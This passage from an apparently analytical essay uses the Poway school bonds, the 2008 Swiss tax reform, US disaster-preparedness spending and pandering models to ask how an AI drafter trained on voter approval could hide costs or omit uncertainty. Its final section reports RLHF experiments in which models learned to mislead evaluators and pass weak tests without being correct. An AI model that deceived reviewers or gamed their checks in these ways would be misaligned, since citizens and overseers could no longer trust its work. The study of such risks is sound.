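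The most likely explanation combines the two. The district made the promise to win the vote, then kept it at a very high price. Nothing suggests that the board planned the 2011 terms in 2008 or compared many designs to find the most popular one. Poway is therefore a weaker example of optimization pressure than a drafter trained on approval would be, but the promise still gave the board a reason to choose the worse loan.

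The promise may not have been necessary. If Boyson and Liu's averages held in Poway, dropping it and stating a tax cost would have reduced support from 63.9 to about 57.5 percent, still enough to pass. This is a rough guess, because their figures are correlations and 2008 was an unusually bad year. An honest account of the 2011 loan would also have been much harder to sell to voters than an ordinary tax increase. Glenn Byers, a Los Angeles County finance official, said of districts that borrow this way: "If they ever told the truth, they would never get these approved".

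Voters eventually removed three of the five board members who approved the loan, and a fourth did not run again. The three lost their seats because reporters had publicised the cost years before the first payment was due. By the time the reports came out, the district could not refinance.

### Limits and disclosure after Poway

The California Legislature's *AB 182* (2013) caps repayments at four times the sum borrowed for each series of school bonds, and limits capital appreciation bonds to 25 years. Districts must be able to repay the longer ones early, starting no later than the tenth year. Before a sale, the board must see the total cost compared with that of ordinary bonds, and the proposal must appear on the agendas of two consecutive public meetings. Poway's loan would have broken all the financial limits. School associations objected that the bill would stop districts from delivering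 projects that voters had already approved, but it passed both houses with no votes against it.

These rules apply after the election, so the California Legislature also changed what voters see beforehand. Districts previously had to estimate the tax rate after the first bond sale, the rate after the last one and the highest rate. All three figures can look harmless when a district designs its borrowing to keep the rate steady. *AB 2551* (2014) added an estimate of total repayments to the statement mailed to voters. The current version of the law, *Elections Code section 9401*, also requires the average tax rate over the life of the debt and the final year of the tax.

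Two further laws put the tax rate, its duration and the annual revenue in the ballot label, which is limited to 75 words. In 2025 legislators passed a bill that would have let sponsors refer voters to the county voter guide instead. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the bill's author claimed that the required figures had lowered passage rates, while opponents replied that many voters read only the label. The governor vetoed the bill because it would reduce transparency. The total repayment still appears only in the mailed statement, so people who read just the label don't see the figure that would have shown how much Poway's loan would cost.

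Stating a cost changes how people vote, but not always for the better. Boyson and Liu found that support fell when a tax cost was stated, but did not fall further when the cost was higher, perhaps because most of the figures were small and similar. The polling firm FM3 (2018) warned that the required details confuse voters and leave less room to describe the projects.

The best evidence on such warnings comes from Texas, which since 2019 has required school bond ballots to include the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". In *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment*, Heller and Lyon (2026) compared school bonds with other local bonds, which carry no such warning, and found that the warning lowered the share of school bonds that passed by about 9 percentage points. When they showed Texas adults hypothetical bonds, the required warning, which gives no dollar amount, cut support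 by 12 points. Stating a large tax increase in dollars cut support by 18.4 points, and stating a small one had no effect. So the vague warning helps voters avoid mistakes when the tax increase is large, but leads to more mistakes when the increase is small.

None of this research isolates the effect of disclosing total repayments. Limits on the loans themselves may matter more, provided they apply to actual outcomes and not just to forecasts. *Measuring K-14 Property Tax Rates Against Proposition 39 Limits*, a 2017 report by the state's debt commission (CDIAC), found that taxes for 88 of 796 school bond measures had risen above the legal maximum. When they sold the bonds, districts only had to project that taxes would stay within the limit. Of the measures over the limit, 45 percent had used capital appreciation bonds, compared with 28 percent of those within it.

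### Searching for the least visible cost

Poway's board worked with a financial consultant and chose one unusual loan. An AI drafter could generate thousands of payment schedules and test each on simulated voters. Suppose the drafter is planning a $100 million loan at 6 percent, repaid in 20 equal annual payments, and must choose how long to delay the first payment.

| Years before payments start | Paid in first ten years | Annual payment | Total repaid | Present cost at 3% |
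|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $87 million | $8.7 million | $174 million | $130 million |
| 5 | $58 million | $11.7 million | $233 million | $150 million |
| 10 | $0 | $15.6 million | $312 million | $173 million |
| 20 | $0 | $28.0 million | $559 million | $230 million |

If voters think only about the first ten years, a drafter rewarded for approval will learn to delay repayment for at least that long. It has no reason to choose ten years over twenty, even though the longer delay adds $57 million to the present cost. Because voters would overlook the cost, it could also borrow more and win extra votes by offering a swimming pool as well as classrooms.

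Disclosure rules would change how a drafter searches for ways to defer costs, but the search would continue. California caps total repayment at four times the sum borrowed, which still allows a single payment at 6 percent interest to be deferred for almost 24 years. A drafter could also defer costs in ways that the bond laws don't cover, such as skipping maintenance or promising larger pensions. It could also leave the repayment terms out of the draft, as Poway did. Citizens could guard against that by rejecting any borrowing that comes without a payment schedule.

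The same search could help voters if the drafter had a reason to use it that way. The drafter could have told the owner of a $300,000 home in Poway that the choice was between paying about $102 a year for 30 years, starting now, and paying nothing for 20 years and then about $750 a year for the next 20. A drafter rewarded only for approval would include that comparison only if it won votes.

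## Hard-to-evaluate provisions in the Swiss tax reform of 2008

In February 2008, Swiss voters narrowly approved a corporate tax reform after reading an official estimate that it would cost the federal government about 83 million francs in the short term. Three years later, the finance minister said that a provision missing from that estimate would cost another 400 to 600 million francs a year. Nobody had worked out the cost of this provision before the vote, so no document could have shown it to voters, whereas a payment schedule would have shown Poway's voters the cost of deferring repayment.

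### Who drafts and who reviews

Swiss lawmaking is probably the closest human analogue to an AI drafting policy for citizens to review. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, prepares most laws, and parliament amends and passes them. Opponents can then force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Citizens vote yes or no on the finished law, and if they reject it, the old law stays in place. The government also writes most of the booklet that every household receives before the vote, so the drafters explain their own work to the people reviewing it.

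Swiss drafters face checks that such an AI would not. They have to win elections, the booklet includes the opponents' arguments, and parties, unions and business groups campaign. Citizens can also launch their own initiatives to amend the constitution.

In 2001 the Swiss government asked for a revenue-neutral tax reform and rejected general tax relief for companies, as Benteli, Bernath and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle. An expert commission, a public consultation and long parliamentary debates produced a more generous reform. Parliament passed the law in March 2007, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the unions collected more than 57,000 signatures against it. On 24 February 2008, voters approved it by 938,744 to 918,990, a margin so small that it would have failed if 10,000 supporters had voted the other way.

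The best-known measure reduced the tax on dividends for people who owned at least 10 percent of a company. Hans-Rudolf Merz, then finance minister, presented the reform as help for small firms. In his press conference notes, *Unternehmens-Steuerreform II* (2008), he called small and medium-sized firms the backbone of the economy and said the reform would free them from many tax constraints. In a survey after the vote, supporters cited help for these firms far more often than any other reason.

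The Bundesgericht, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, quoted the booklet at length in its judgment *1C_182/2011* (2011). The government estimated short-term federal losses of 56 million francs from lower taxes on dividends and 27 million from lower taxes on owners who close their businesses. The cantons could lose up to 850 million, depending on how they used their new options. The government added that federal revenue might even rise in the long run because the reform would stimulate the economy. Opponents warned of losses of up to 2 billion francs, and the government replied that the expected losses were manageable.

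### The capital contribution rule

Investors often pay more for a new share than its face value, and the difference is called the premium. In *Unternehmenssteuerreform II*, an essay written in 2011, Kiener Nellen (2018) gives the example of a bank that issues a share with a face value of 1 franc for 40 francs, a premium of 39 francs. Under the old law, shareholders got the face value back tax-free but owed income tax on any premium the company repaid. The reform made repaid premiums tax-free as well, if shareholders had paid them in since the start of 1997.

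Tax-free repayment of premiums sounds fair because nobody should owe income tax for getting their own money back, though the shareholder who receives the money need not be the one who paid it in. A company can also use its old premiums to pay shareholders and keep this year's profit, which replaces a taxable dividend with a tax-free repayment. The cost to the state therefore depends on how much premium companies hold, how quickly they pay it out instead of dividends, and how many foreign companies move to Switzerland to use the rule. Voters had no figures for any of this in 2008.

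The government's bill exempted only contributions that shareholders had made "directly". According to Kiener Nellen, a Social Democratic member of parliament who opposed the reform, a committee of the upper house deleted that word at the request of industrial holding companies. Corporate groups could then claim the exemption for contributions that had passed through related companies, which made the law's cost even harder to estimate. Kiener Nellen says that neither the tax office nor Merz warned parliament that the deletion would increase the losses.

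The rule took effect in January 2011. By May, companies had registered 296 billion francs of premiums for tax-free repayment. If they paid out 1 percent of this each year instead of taxable dividends, shareholders would receive about 3 billion francs of untaxed income.

| Source of estimate | Expected losses |
|---|---|
| Government's booklet, 2008 | 83 million francs (federal) and up to 850 million (cantons), with no period stated |
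| Opponents, 2008 | Up to 2 billion |
| Finance minister, March 2011 | 400 to 600 million a year, or 4 to 6 billion over ten years |
| Finance minister, June 2011 | At least 500 to 600 million a year, plus 1.2 billion in 2011 |
| A complainant, later in 2011 | 15 billion in total |

The finance minister's figures are for the capital contribution rule, which the booklet mentioned without giving any cost. In *Die Kassation von mangelhaften Volksabstimmungen auf Bundesebene* (2013), the legal scholar Goran Seferovic compares the booklet's maximum of 933 million francs with the later 4 to 6 billion and concludes that the losses were four to six times the estimate. This is probably unfair to the government, because the booklet's figures look like annual ones, and ten years at 933 million would come to more than 9 billion. A better comparison is between the federal estimate of 83 million and the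 several hundred million a year that the government had left out.

### The court's ruling in 2011

Kiener Nellen asked the Bundesgericht to annul the vote, as did another member of parliament and a private citizen. In December 2011, the court found that the official information had violated voters' constitutional right to form their opinion freely. It also found that this might have changed the result, but it let the vote stand.

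The judges objected that nobody had told voters that the losses from the capital contribution rule were impossible to estimate. The government had told parliament so in 2005 but left the warning out of the booklet. The court considered such a warning the indispensable minimum. The forecast was also wrong, but the court did not treat error alone as grounds for objection. In an earlier case about Zurich airport, it had accepted traffic forecasts that soon proved far too low, because the authorities had prepared them carefully, explained their basis and pointed out the uncertainty.

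The precise figures for other measures made the omission worse, and a booklet without any figures might have misled voters less. Those who read "56 million" and "27 million" could reasonably assume that the government was able to estimate the losses in general. They knew that the two sides disagreed about the total, but neither side had mentioned that an important part of the reform had no estimate.

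The court let the vote stand to preserve legal certainty. Most of the law had been in force since 2009, and companies had made plans based on it. Disrupting those plans would have breached good faith, and protecting only the companies that had already acted would have treated the others unequally. The judges also doubted that anyone could repeat the vote under the same conditions years later. They refused to declare the violation in the formal ruling, so it appears only in their reasoning.

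Seferovic finds it odd to protect people's trust in a law that passed in a defective vote. He suggests the court could have annulled the vote but kept the law in force until citizens voted again, as it had done with a Zurich tax law in the 1980s. This would have avoided a sudden gap in the law without making the flawed approval permanent.

His proposal matters for any drafter whose mistakes take years to discover. The costs of the reform became clear only when companies began to use it, and by then their use of it was a reason to keep it. Under the court's approach, a cost that stays hidden for three years helps the drafter win the vote and then makes the result hard to undo.

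### The vote annulled in 2019

In February 2016, Swiss voters rejected an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the higher tax that some couples pay because they are married. The government's voting booklet said about 80,000 two-income couples were affected, along with pensioners. According to the database Swissvotes, the government admitted in 2018 that it had forgotten to count couples with children, and that the correct figure was about 454,000. In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had annulled a national vote.

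According to Universität Zürich's *Demokratie Newsletter* (2019), the court decided that legal certainty was no obstacle this time because the irregularities were blatant and the result was close. But the 2008 result was even closer. The yes side won by 1.1 percent of the votes cast, while the initiative lost by 1.7 percent, according to Bundesgericht's *147 I 206* (2020). The court had also called the earlier violation serious.

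A more convincing difference is that voters rejected the 2016 proposal. No new law had come into force, so nobody had made plans that annulling the vote would upset. If this explains the two rulings, courts can more easily correct a mistaken rejection than a mistaken approval, which favours a drafter who wants laws to pass.

Citizens never voted on the initiative again because its sponsors withdrew it in February 2020 (Bundeskanzlei, *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Für Ehe und Familie*, 2020), and the court later confirmed that they could. The ruling may still have made officials more careful. According to Swissinfo's press review, *Swiss papers welcome historic vote decision*, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung expected more cautious estimates and more emphasis on uncertainty. Two other newspapers said the government should have received the same warning over the 2008 vote.

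### Business's reply

In *Tax reforms* (2011), the business federation economiesuisse argues that the outcry over lost revenue is one-sided because critics add up losses and ignore gains. It notes that federal revenue had almost doubled since 1990 despite several tax reforms. It also argues that nobody can know what the capital contribution rule will cost, and points out that the losses forecast for the 1997 corporate tax reform never occurred.

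Some of the losses were less alarming than they sounded. economiesuisse notes that the drop of 1.2 billion francs in 2011 concerned withholding tax, which the state collects on dividends and largely refunds to Swiss residents who declare them. Lower receipts in 2011 would mean lower refunds in 2012. Profits that a company keeps while it repays premiums also remain taxable when it later pays them out. If a company moved to Switzerland because of the rule, its tax-free payments were not all lost revenue, because it might otherwise have stayed abroad and paid Switzerland nothing.

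The growth in total revenue is weaker evidence. Nearly all of it came before the rule took effect in 2011, and it does not show how much revenue Switzerland would have collected without the reform.

If business was right that nobody could forecast the cost, that supports the court's criticism, because voters should have been told the cost was unpredictable. In the booklet, the government predicted that economic growth from the reform would eventually bring social insurance an extra 23 to 67 million francs. This gain was also speculative, yet the government included it and didn't mention the speculative loss.

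### Honest error or concealment?

Kiener Nellen calls the vote a fraud. She argues that the government hid the losses because the reform would otherwise have failed. In her account, members of a parliamentary committee asked how much revenue the reform would cost, a tax office official said there were no estimates, and Merz did not comment. The committee's majority also refused to hear outside experts. In April 2011 the head of the tax office admitted mistakes and gaps in the information about lost revenue.

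The government has a reasonable defence. The Federal Council explained in a June 2011 decision that companies had no duty to list premiums separately in their accounts (Bundesrat, 2012). The rule affected about 300,000 companies and cooperatives, and any that answered a survey would have had reason to understate their reserves. About two thirds of the premiums registered by May 2011 either came from companies that had moved to Switzerland since 2008 or dated from 2007 to 2010, when many firms raised new capital during the financial crisis. Officials therefore could not have found most of the 296 billion francs before the vote.

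The opponents had not found the problem either. They had every reason to publicise a large hidden cost and warned of heavy losses, but never pointed out that this rule had no estimate. According to the legal journal *Gesetzgebungs-Agenda 2012/1* (2012), the losses were unknown both when parliament debated the law and when citizens voted on it.

Kiener Nellen and the court also disagree about when the exemption for premiums going back to 1997 entered the bill. Kiener Nellen says the government included it in 2005 at the request of business groups, but the court says the government's 2005 report to parliament did not yet contain it. If the court is right, later changes to the bill made the government's explanation out of date. Even on Kiener Nellen's account, careless editing was part of the problem, because she says officials copied a passage on withholding tax from an earlier draft without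 adapting it to the new rule.

None of this explains why the booklet left out the warning parliament had received. Even without knowing the size of the losses, the government could have said that it had no estimate. The government was advertising the reform's measures for small and medium-sized firms, and Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, the finance minister in 2011, told parliament that the booklet had given only the losses from those measures.

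The evidence best supports the view that the error went uncorrected because it helped the reform. Officials knew that an estimate was missing but probably did not know how large the cost would be. The finance ministry would almost certainly have caught a mistake that made the reform look 500 million francs a year more expensive, because it would have threatened the result of the vote, but nobody on the government's side had a similar reason to look for a missing cost.

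Other Swiss estimates have been wrong in the same direction. Swissinfo's *Swiss government guilty of repeated miscalculation* reports that the government expected membership of the Schengen border agreement to cost 7.4 million francs a year, but it cost 100 million. It also compares a forecast of 8,000 to 10,000 additional immigrants under a treaty with the European Union with the actual figure of 80,000. Both errors made the proposals look better to hesitant voters. But a critic of the government supplied some of the article's examples, and officials have also been too pessimistic, as when they forecast losses from the 1997 tax reform.

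An AI drafter could also produce a booklet without the warning, even if it knew nothing about the hidden cost, because such versions would probably score higher with simulated voters and be selected. Training on approval can likewise favour programs that pass simple tests but do not work.

### Voters tend to reject complex proposals

Complex proposals do worse in Swiss votes than simple ones, which suggests that obscurity alone does not help a drafter. Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, studied 223 national votes between 1981 and 2010. They measured complexity by the number of words in the information and debate sections of the voter booklet, and combined this with surveys of how people had voted. Moving a proposal from the simplest tenth to the most complex tenth would lower its approval by 5.6 percentage points.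 If all the proposals became that much more complex, another 12 percent of them would fail.

A voter who doesn't understand a proposed change can avoid the risk by voting to keep the law she knows. People who said they had found it hard to form an opinion were 4.7 points more likely to reject a proposal. Complexity also keeps some people at home, and they tend to be people who would have voted no. This reduces the effect of complexity on the result, and ignoring it would overstate that effect by almost half. Less educated voters were more likely both to abstain and to vote no, especially on complex proposals.

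Word counts are a rough measure of complexity. A proposal may have a long booklet entry because it is controversial, and controversy could itself cost votes. Hessami and Resnjanskij found the same effect among people who had not used the booklet, which suggests that the length reflects something about the proposal. They also found no sign that the government made proposals more or less complex to get the result it wanted.

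But this research measures complexity that adds to the length of the text, so it doesn't capture a cost that nobody mentions. The capital contribution rule was very hard to evaluate, but its basic idea was simple, and the figures printed for the other measures made the whole reform look well understood. A drafter can exploit a provision like this only if voters don't notice how hard it is to judge, because many will vote no once they do. A tenth of the effect that Hessami and Resnjanskij estimate would have been enough to defeat the reform in 2008.

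So a drafter selected for winning approval would tend to write short explanations with confident figures, even for policies whose effects are uncertain. Rules that require plain language or limit a proposal's length would not prevent this and might encourage it. A better rule would follow the court's minimum standard and require a cost estimate for every important provision or a clear statement that none exists. Honest drafters would lose some votes by admitting uncertainty, so voters would sometimes reject good policies.

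### The defeat of the next reform

In her 2011 essay, Kiener Nellen predicted that voters would not accept a third corporate tax reform after the "fraud" of 2008. In February 2017, 59 percent of them rejected it. JURIST's *Switzerland voters oppose corporate tax reform proposal* explains that the government wanted to replace the special low taxes for foreign companies, which other countries had criticised, with new tax breaks for all companies. Opponents feared that public services would lose money.

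The result fits the idea that voters punish a drafter who has misled them, but does not prove it. This was a different reform with different winners and losers, and voters could have rejected it on its merits or because it was complex. Separating these reasons from distrust left over from 2008 would require surveys of why people voted no.

If distrust did play a part, repeated review can discipline a drafter in a way that a single vote cannot, because the drafter has to consider how a hidden cost will affect its later proposals as well as the current one. This only works if voters learn of the cost before a later vote and connect it with whoever wrote the earlier law. In Switzerland, companies revealed the cost when they registered their premiums, and opponents kept reminding the public about it. Later votes would do little to deter a drafter that expected to be replaced before voters discovered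 the cost.

The penalty would also fall on a later law instead of the 2008 reform. Parliament refused to reopen that reform, so its beneficiaries kept their tax-free payments, while voters rejected the 2017 proposal, whatever its merits. An AI that drafted all of a country's laws would have more reason than a finance minister to protect its reputation, because far more of its future proposals would be at stake. But if citizens stopped trusting it, they might reject its good laws along with its bad ones.

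## Unseen benefits of disaster preparedness in the United States

A drafter that expects citizens to reject a good policy may never propose it. The resulting loss is harder to notice than the hidden costs in Poway and Switzerland, which people discovered when payments approached or companies filed their paperwork. If a government never proposes a levee and the river floods, the damage looks like bad luck, and there is no ballot or court case to review. American disaster policy shows how large such a loss can be, although researchers disagree about whether voters are the obstacle.

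### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. It compares each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to estimate how spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party.

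Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Yet counties that had received more preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles suffered less damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle, and about $15 over all later cycles, assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent annual depreciation. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for that total, but even $3 would be a good return. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites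 a newer figure of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

In the 2000 election cycle, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. At the estimated average return of $15 per dollar, spending another dollar per person on preparedness would have cost $291 million and left the public about $4 billion better off. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first, so extra spending would return less than the average.

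The evidence that impatience explains the voters' indifference is weak. Relief in the election year won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters also gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, or for especially large ones. The form of the spending mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared needs, so voters may be rewarding direct payments rather than relief itself.

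### Do voters oppose preparedness or fail to notice it?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". But people choose a president for many reasons, and most have probably never heard how much the federal government spent on their county's flood defences. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election results show whether voters rewarded the spending, not whether they wanted it.

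In 2021, Gilens and colleagues asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should prioritize disaster prevention or relief. Prevention was the choice of 69 percent, and relief of 20 percent. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for it and 0.72 among people who had also read arguments for relief.

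These answers may overstate support for real projects. The survey described prevention as the government spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes the spending works. A voter considering an actual levee must judge whether the town needs it and whether it will hold. Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that support varies greatly between specific measures.

Healy and Malhotra's better evidence is that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. In these votes, people were judging a proposal, as they would in citizen review. Healy and Malhotra report that 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control in 2006. The measure won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not directly protect the county. Experts had called the state's flood risk a "ticking time bomb" in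 January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Voters may not care about prevention until a disaster happens, or politicians may be afraid to propose it before then.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) attribute weak support for preparedness partly to missing information. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave preparedness 48 percent. That is far above the actual federal share, which WashU, Bechtel's university, puts at 3 percent between 1985 and 2010. People who had lived through disasters did not allocate more to preparedness than others did.

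Some participants first read that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group's average of $44 million. If missing information is the problem, a drafter that explains a policy well can close part of the gap. But $5 million is a small increase in response to such a large claimed saving. The text also explicitly described preparedness as "much less costly" than relief, so some people may simply have followed its suggestion.

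Another of their experiments suggests that voters pay little attention to value for money. Participants considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. When its price fell from $14 million to $2 million, average support rose by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale, from about 63 to 68. A drafter rewarded for approval would have little reason to look for a cheaper dam.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assume that voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If so, an AI that predicted approval accurately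 would propose more preparedness than politicians do, and selecting drafts for approval would improve policy. But this would depend on the training data, since preparedness wins no votes in the presidential results but often passes in ballot measures.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) describes a problem that better explanations and better polling would do less to solve. In its model, fully rational voters know that the government spends too little on prevention but would still punish an incumbent who spent more, because they cannot see his motives. A sea wall might protect the town or enrich the governor's friends, and a corrupt governor would give the same speech in its favour as an honest one. The people Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not find corruption an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against this account.

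### Why a politician may choose the worse policy

In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of pandering that does not require voters to be foolish or politicians to be corrupt. It works as follows:

1. One of two policies, X or Y, is better for the public. Voters think it is probably X.
2. The incumbent gets a private signal about which is better. Competent incumbents get more accurate signals, but voters do not know how competent this one is.
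3. He chooses a policy, which voters observe.
4. Before the election, voters may or may not learn whether he chose correctly.
5. They use what they have seen to judge his competence, and re-elect him if he seems better than the challenger.

Suppose voters think X is best with probability 0.7. An incumbent of modest competence has a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and it favours Y. The probability that Y is best is now:

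(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Y is therefore the better choice for the public, but choosing X would make him look more competent. Suppose half of all incumbents are highly competent and always know the right answer, and that every incumbent follows his own signal. The highly competent ones choose X 70 percent of the time and the others choose it 62 percent of the time. A voter who sees X should raise her estimate of the chance that the incumbent is highly competent from 50 to 53 percent, and a voter who sees Y should lower it to 44 percent. If the challenger has a 50 percent chance of being highly competent and nobody yet knows how the policy turned out, the incumbent wins the election if he chose X and loses if he chose Y.

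Shotts calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof", as Snyder (2011) explains in an article on his research. Voters re-elect an incumbent who made the popular choice unless events prove him wrong, but re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove him right. If r is the probability that they learn the outcome in time, the incumbent's chances of re-election are:

- 1 − 0.63r if he chooses X
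- 0.63r if he chooses Y

X is safer unless r is above about 0.79. A levee is tested when the river floods, and a river that floods badly once in ten years on average has only a 34 percent chance of doing so in a four-year term.

In the model, he chooses Y if voters are likely enough to learn the outcome, or if he is so far ahead of or behind the challenger that his choice cannot change the election result. He may also choose Y if he cares enough about the policy. Suppose choosing the right policy is worth 1 to him. If voters never learn the outcome, he chooses Y only if re-election is worth less than about 0.26. If they have an even chance of learning it, he chooses Y as long as re-election is worth less than about 0.71.

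Pandering also becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common. If less competent incumbents switched to X in about a fifth of the cases where their signal favoured Y, they would choose X as often as highly competent incumbents do, and choosing X would no longer be a sign of competence.

Snyder recounts a likely example from 1950, when Earl Warren, the governor of California, was seeking re-election and the public was frightened of communism. Warren proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after denouncing one for university staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show he knew that the oath would probably be ineffective and that it violated the spirit of the First Amendment.

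Giving voters more information usually reduces pandering, but not always. In a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, a politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy because he fears that well-meaning journalists will mistakenly criticize it. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani 2022) extends the original model to voters who decide when to put effort into checking a politician's choices. They generally check unpopular choices more closely, so a strong incumbent may choose a popular policy to avoid scrutiny. Independent advisers to citizen reviewers could also discourage good but unpopular policies if the advisers were known to make mistakes.

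### When citizens vote on the text

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts describe voters who use a policy to judge a politician's competence. In citizen review, people vote on the text itself. They might believe an AI drafter knows far more than they do and still reject its proposal because they doubt the drafter is honest.

The same numbers determine how much reviewers must trust the drafter before approving Y. Suppose they know that its signal is right 80 percent of the time. If they are certain that the drafter reports the signal honestly, a proposal for Y raises their own estimate to 0.63, and they approve. If they suspect that it might propose Y whatever its signal, perhaps because a supplier would profit, they should approve only if they are at least 80 percent sure that it is honest. If the signal were always right, they would still need to be 57 percent sure, so greater accuracy reduces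 the trust they need but does not replace it.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models a situation closer to a veto. An adviser recommends one of two projects, and a decision-maker either accepts it or keeps the status quo. They agree about which project is better, but the adviser gains nothing if the decision-maker keeps the status quo, much like a drafter rewarded only when a proposal passes. Project 1 is worth either 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6, with each project's two values equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values.

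Suppose the status quo is worth 5.2. If the adviser always recommended the better project, project 1 would be worth 7 when recommended, and project 2 would be worth 5 on average when recommended. The decision-maker would therefore reject a recommendation of project 2, so the adviser has a reason to recommend project 1 even when project 2 is better.

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the adviser recommends project 1 in a third of the cases where it is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4. The decision-maker always accepts project 1, so she sometimes ends up with a project worth 1. She turns down project 2 three times out of four, even when it is worth 6. She gets 5.75 on average, compared with 6.3 if she could see the values herself.

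Project 2 is worth more on average, but the adviser panders towards project 1 because its best case is more impressive. Similarly, a drafter could learn to favour proposals that would be spectacular if they worked over dependable ones such as drainage. Che and colleagues note that the problem would be trivial if the decision-maker could observe the value of whatever the adviser recommended.

Citizens who can only veto policies also cannot bring back one that the drafter leaves out. Under an elected government, a challenger can campaign for the levee. Pettit credits elections with this protection against overlooked options. If an AI is the only drafter, citizens could require it to publish the policies that it estimated would be beneficial but expected them to reject. This would work only if the AI estimated benefit separately from approval, and training on approval alone would not reward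 it for doing so.

### When the drafter knows much more than its reviewers

A more competent drafter has good reason to disagree with its reviewers more often. Suppose the reviewers are 90 percent sure that X is better than Y. If a drafter whose signal is right 80 percent of the time gets a signal for Y, the chance that Y is better is 31 percent, so it should defer to the reviewers. If its signal is right 99 percent of the time, the chance is 92 percent, and proposing X would be pandering. The more accurate drafter has grounds to contradict the reviewers on about 11 percent of such questions, and the less accurate one on none.

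A highly competent drafter could do the most good in those cases of disagreement, because the reviewers would not have thought of the policy or would have dismissed it. To get such a policy approved, the drafter has to persuade people of something they find unlikely, often without proof they can check before the vote.

A drafter needs much the same skills to win citizens' support for a useful levee as to mislead them into supporting a useless one. In both cases, it has to know which objections people will raise, choose examples they will remember and decide which figures to put first. The participants who read that preparation could have cut Katrina's cost to $7 billion had no way to check the number, and a false one might have persuaded them just as much. In the experiments on persuasion, making models more convincing also tended to make them less accurate.

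Training a drafter to be less persuasive would make it worse at deceiving people, but also worse at convincing them of surprising truths. Making honest claims easier to distinguish from false ones would be better. A drafter proposing flood defences could publish the damage records behind its forecast, including those from places where similar defences failed, and let engineers with no stake in its success check the calculation. Reviewers would still have to trust the engineers, but would not have to rely on the drafter's word alone.

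## Approval-seeking in models trained on human feedback

Developers have trained many models on people's approval of their answers, though nobody has trained one on referendums. In some experiments, researchers knew which answers were right, so they could measure approval and quality separately, which Swiss officials could not have done with the 2008 tax reform.

### Approval without correctness

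In the best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and hired people to judge the results. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

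For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked them. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This crude reward matched human verdicts better than actual correctness did.

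| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, it improved, and the remaining wrong answers fooled people far less often.

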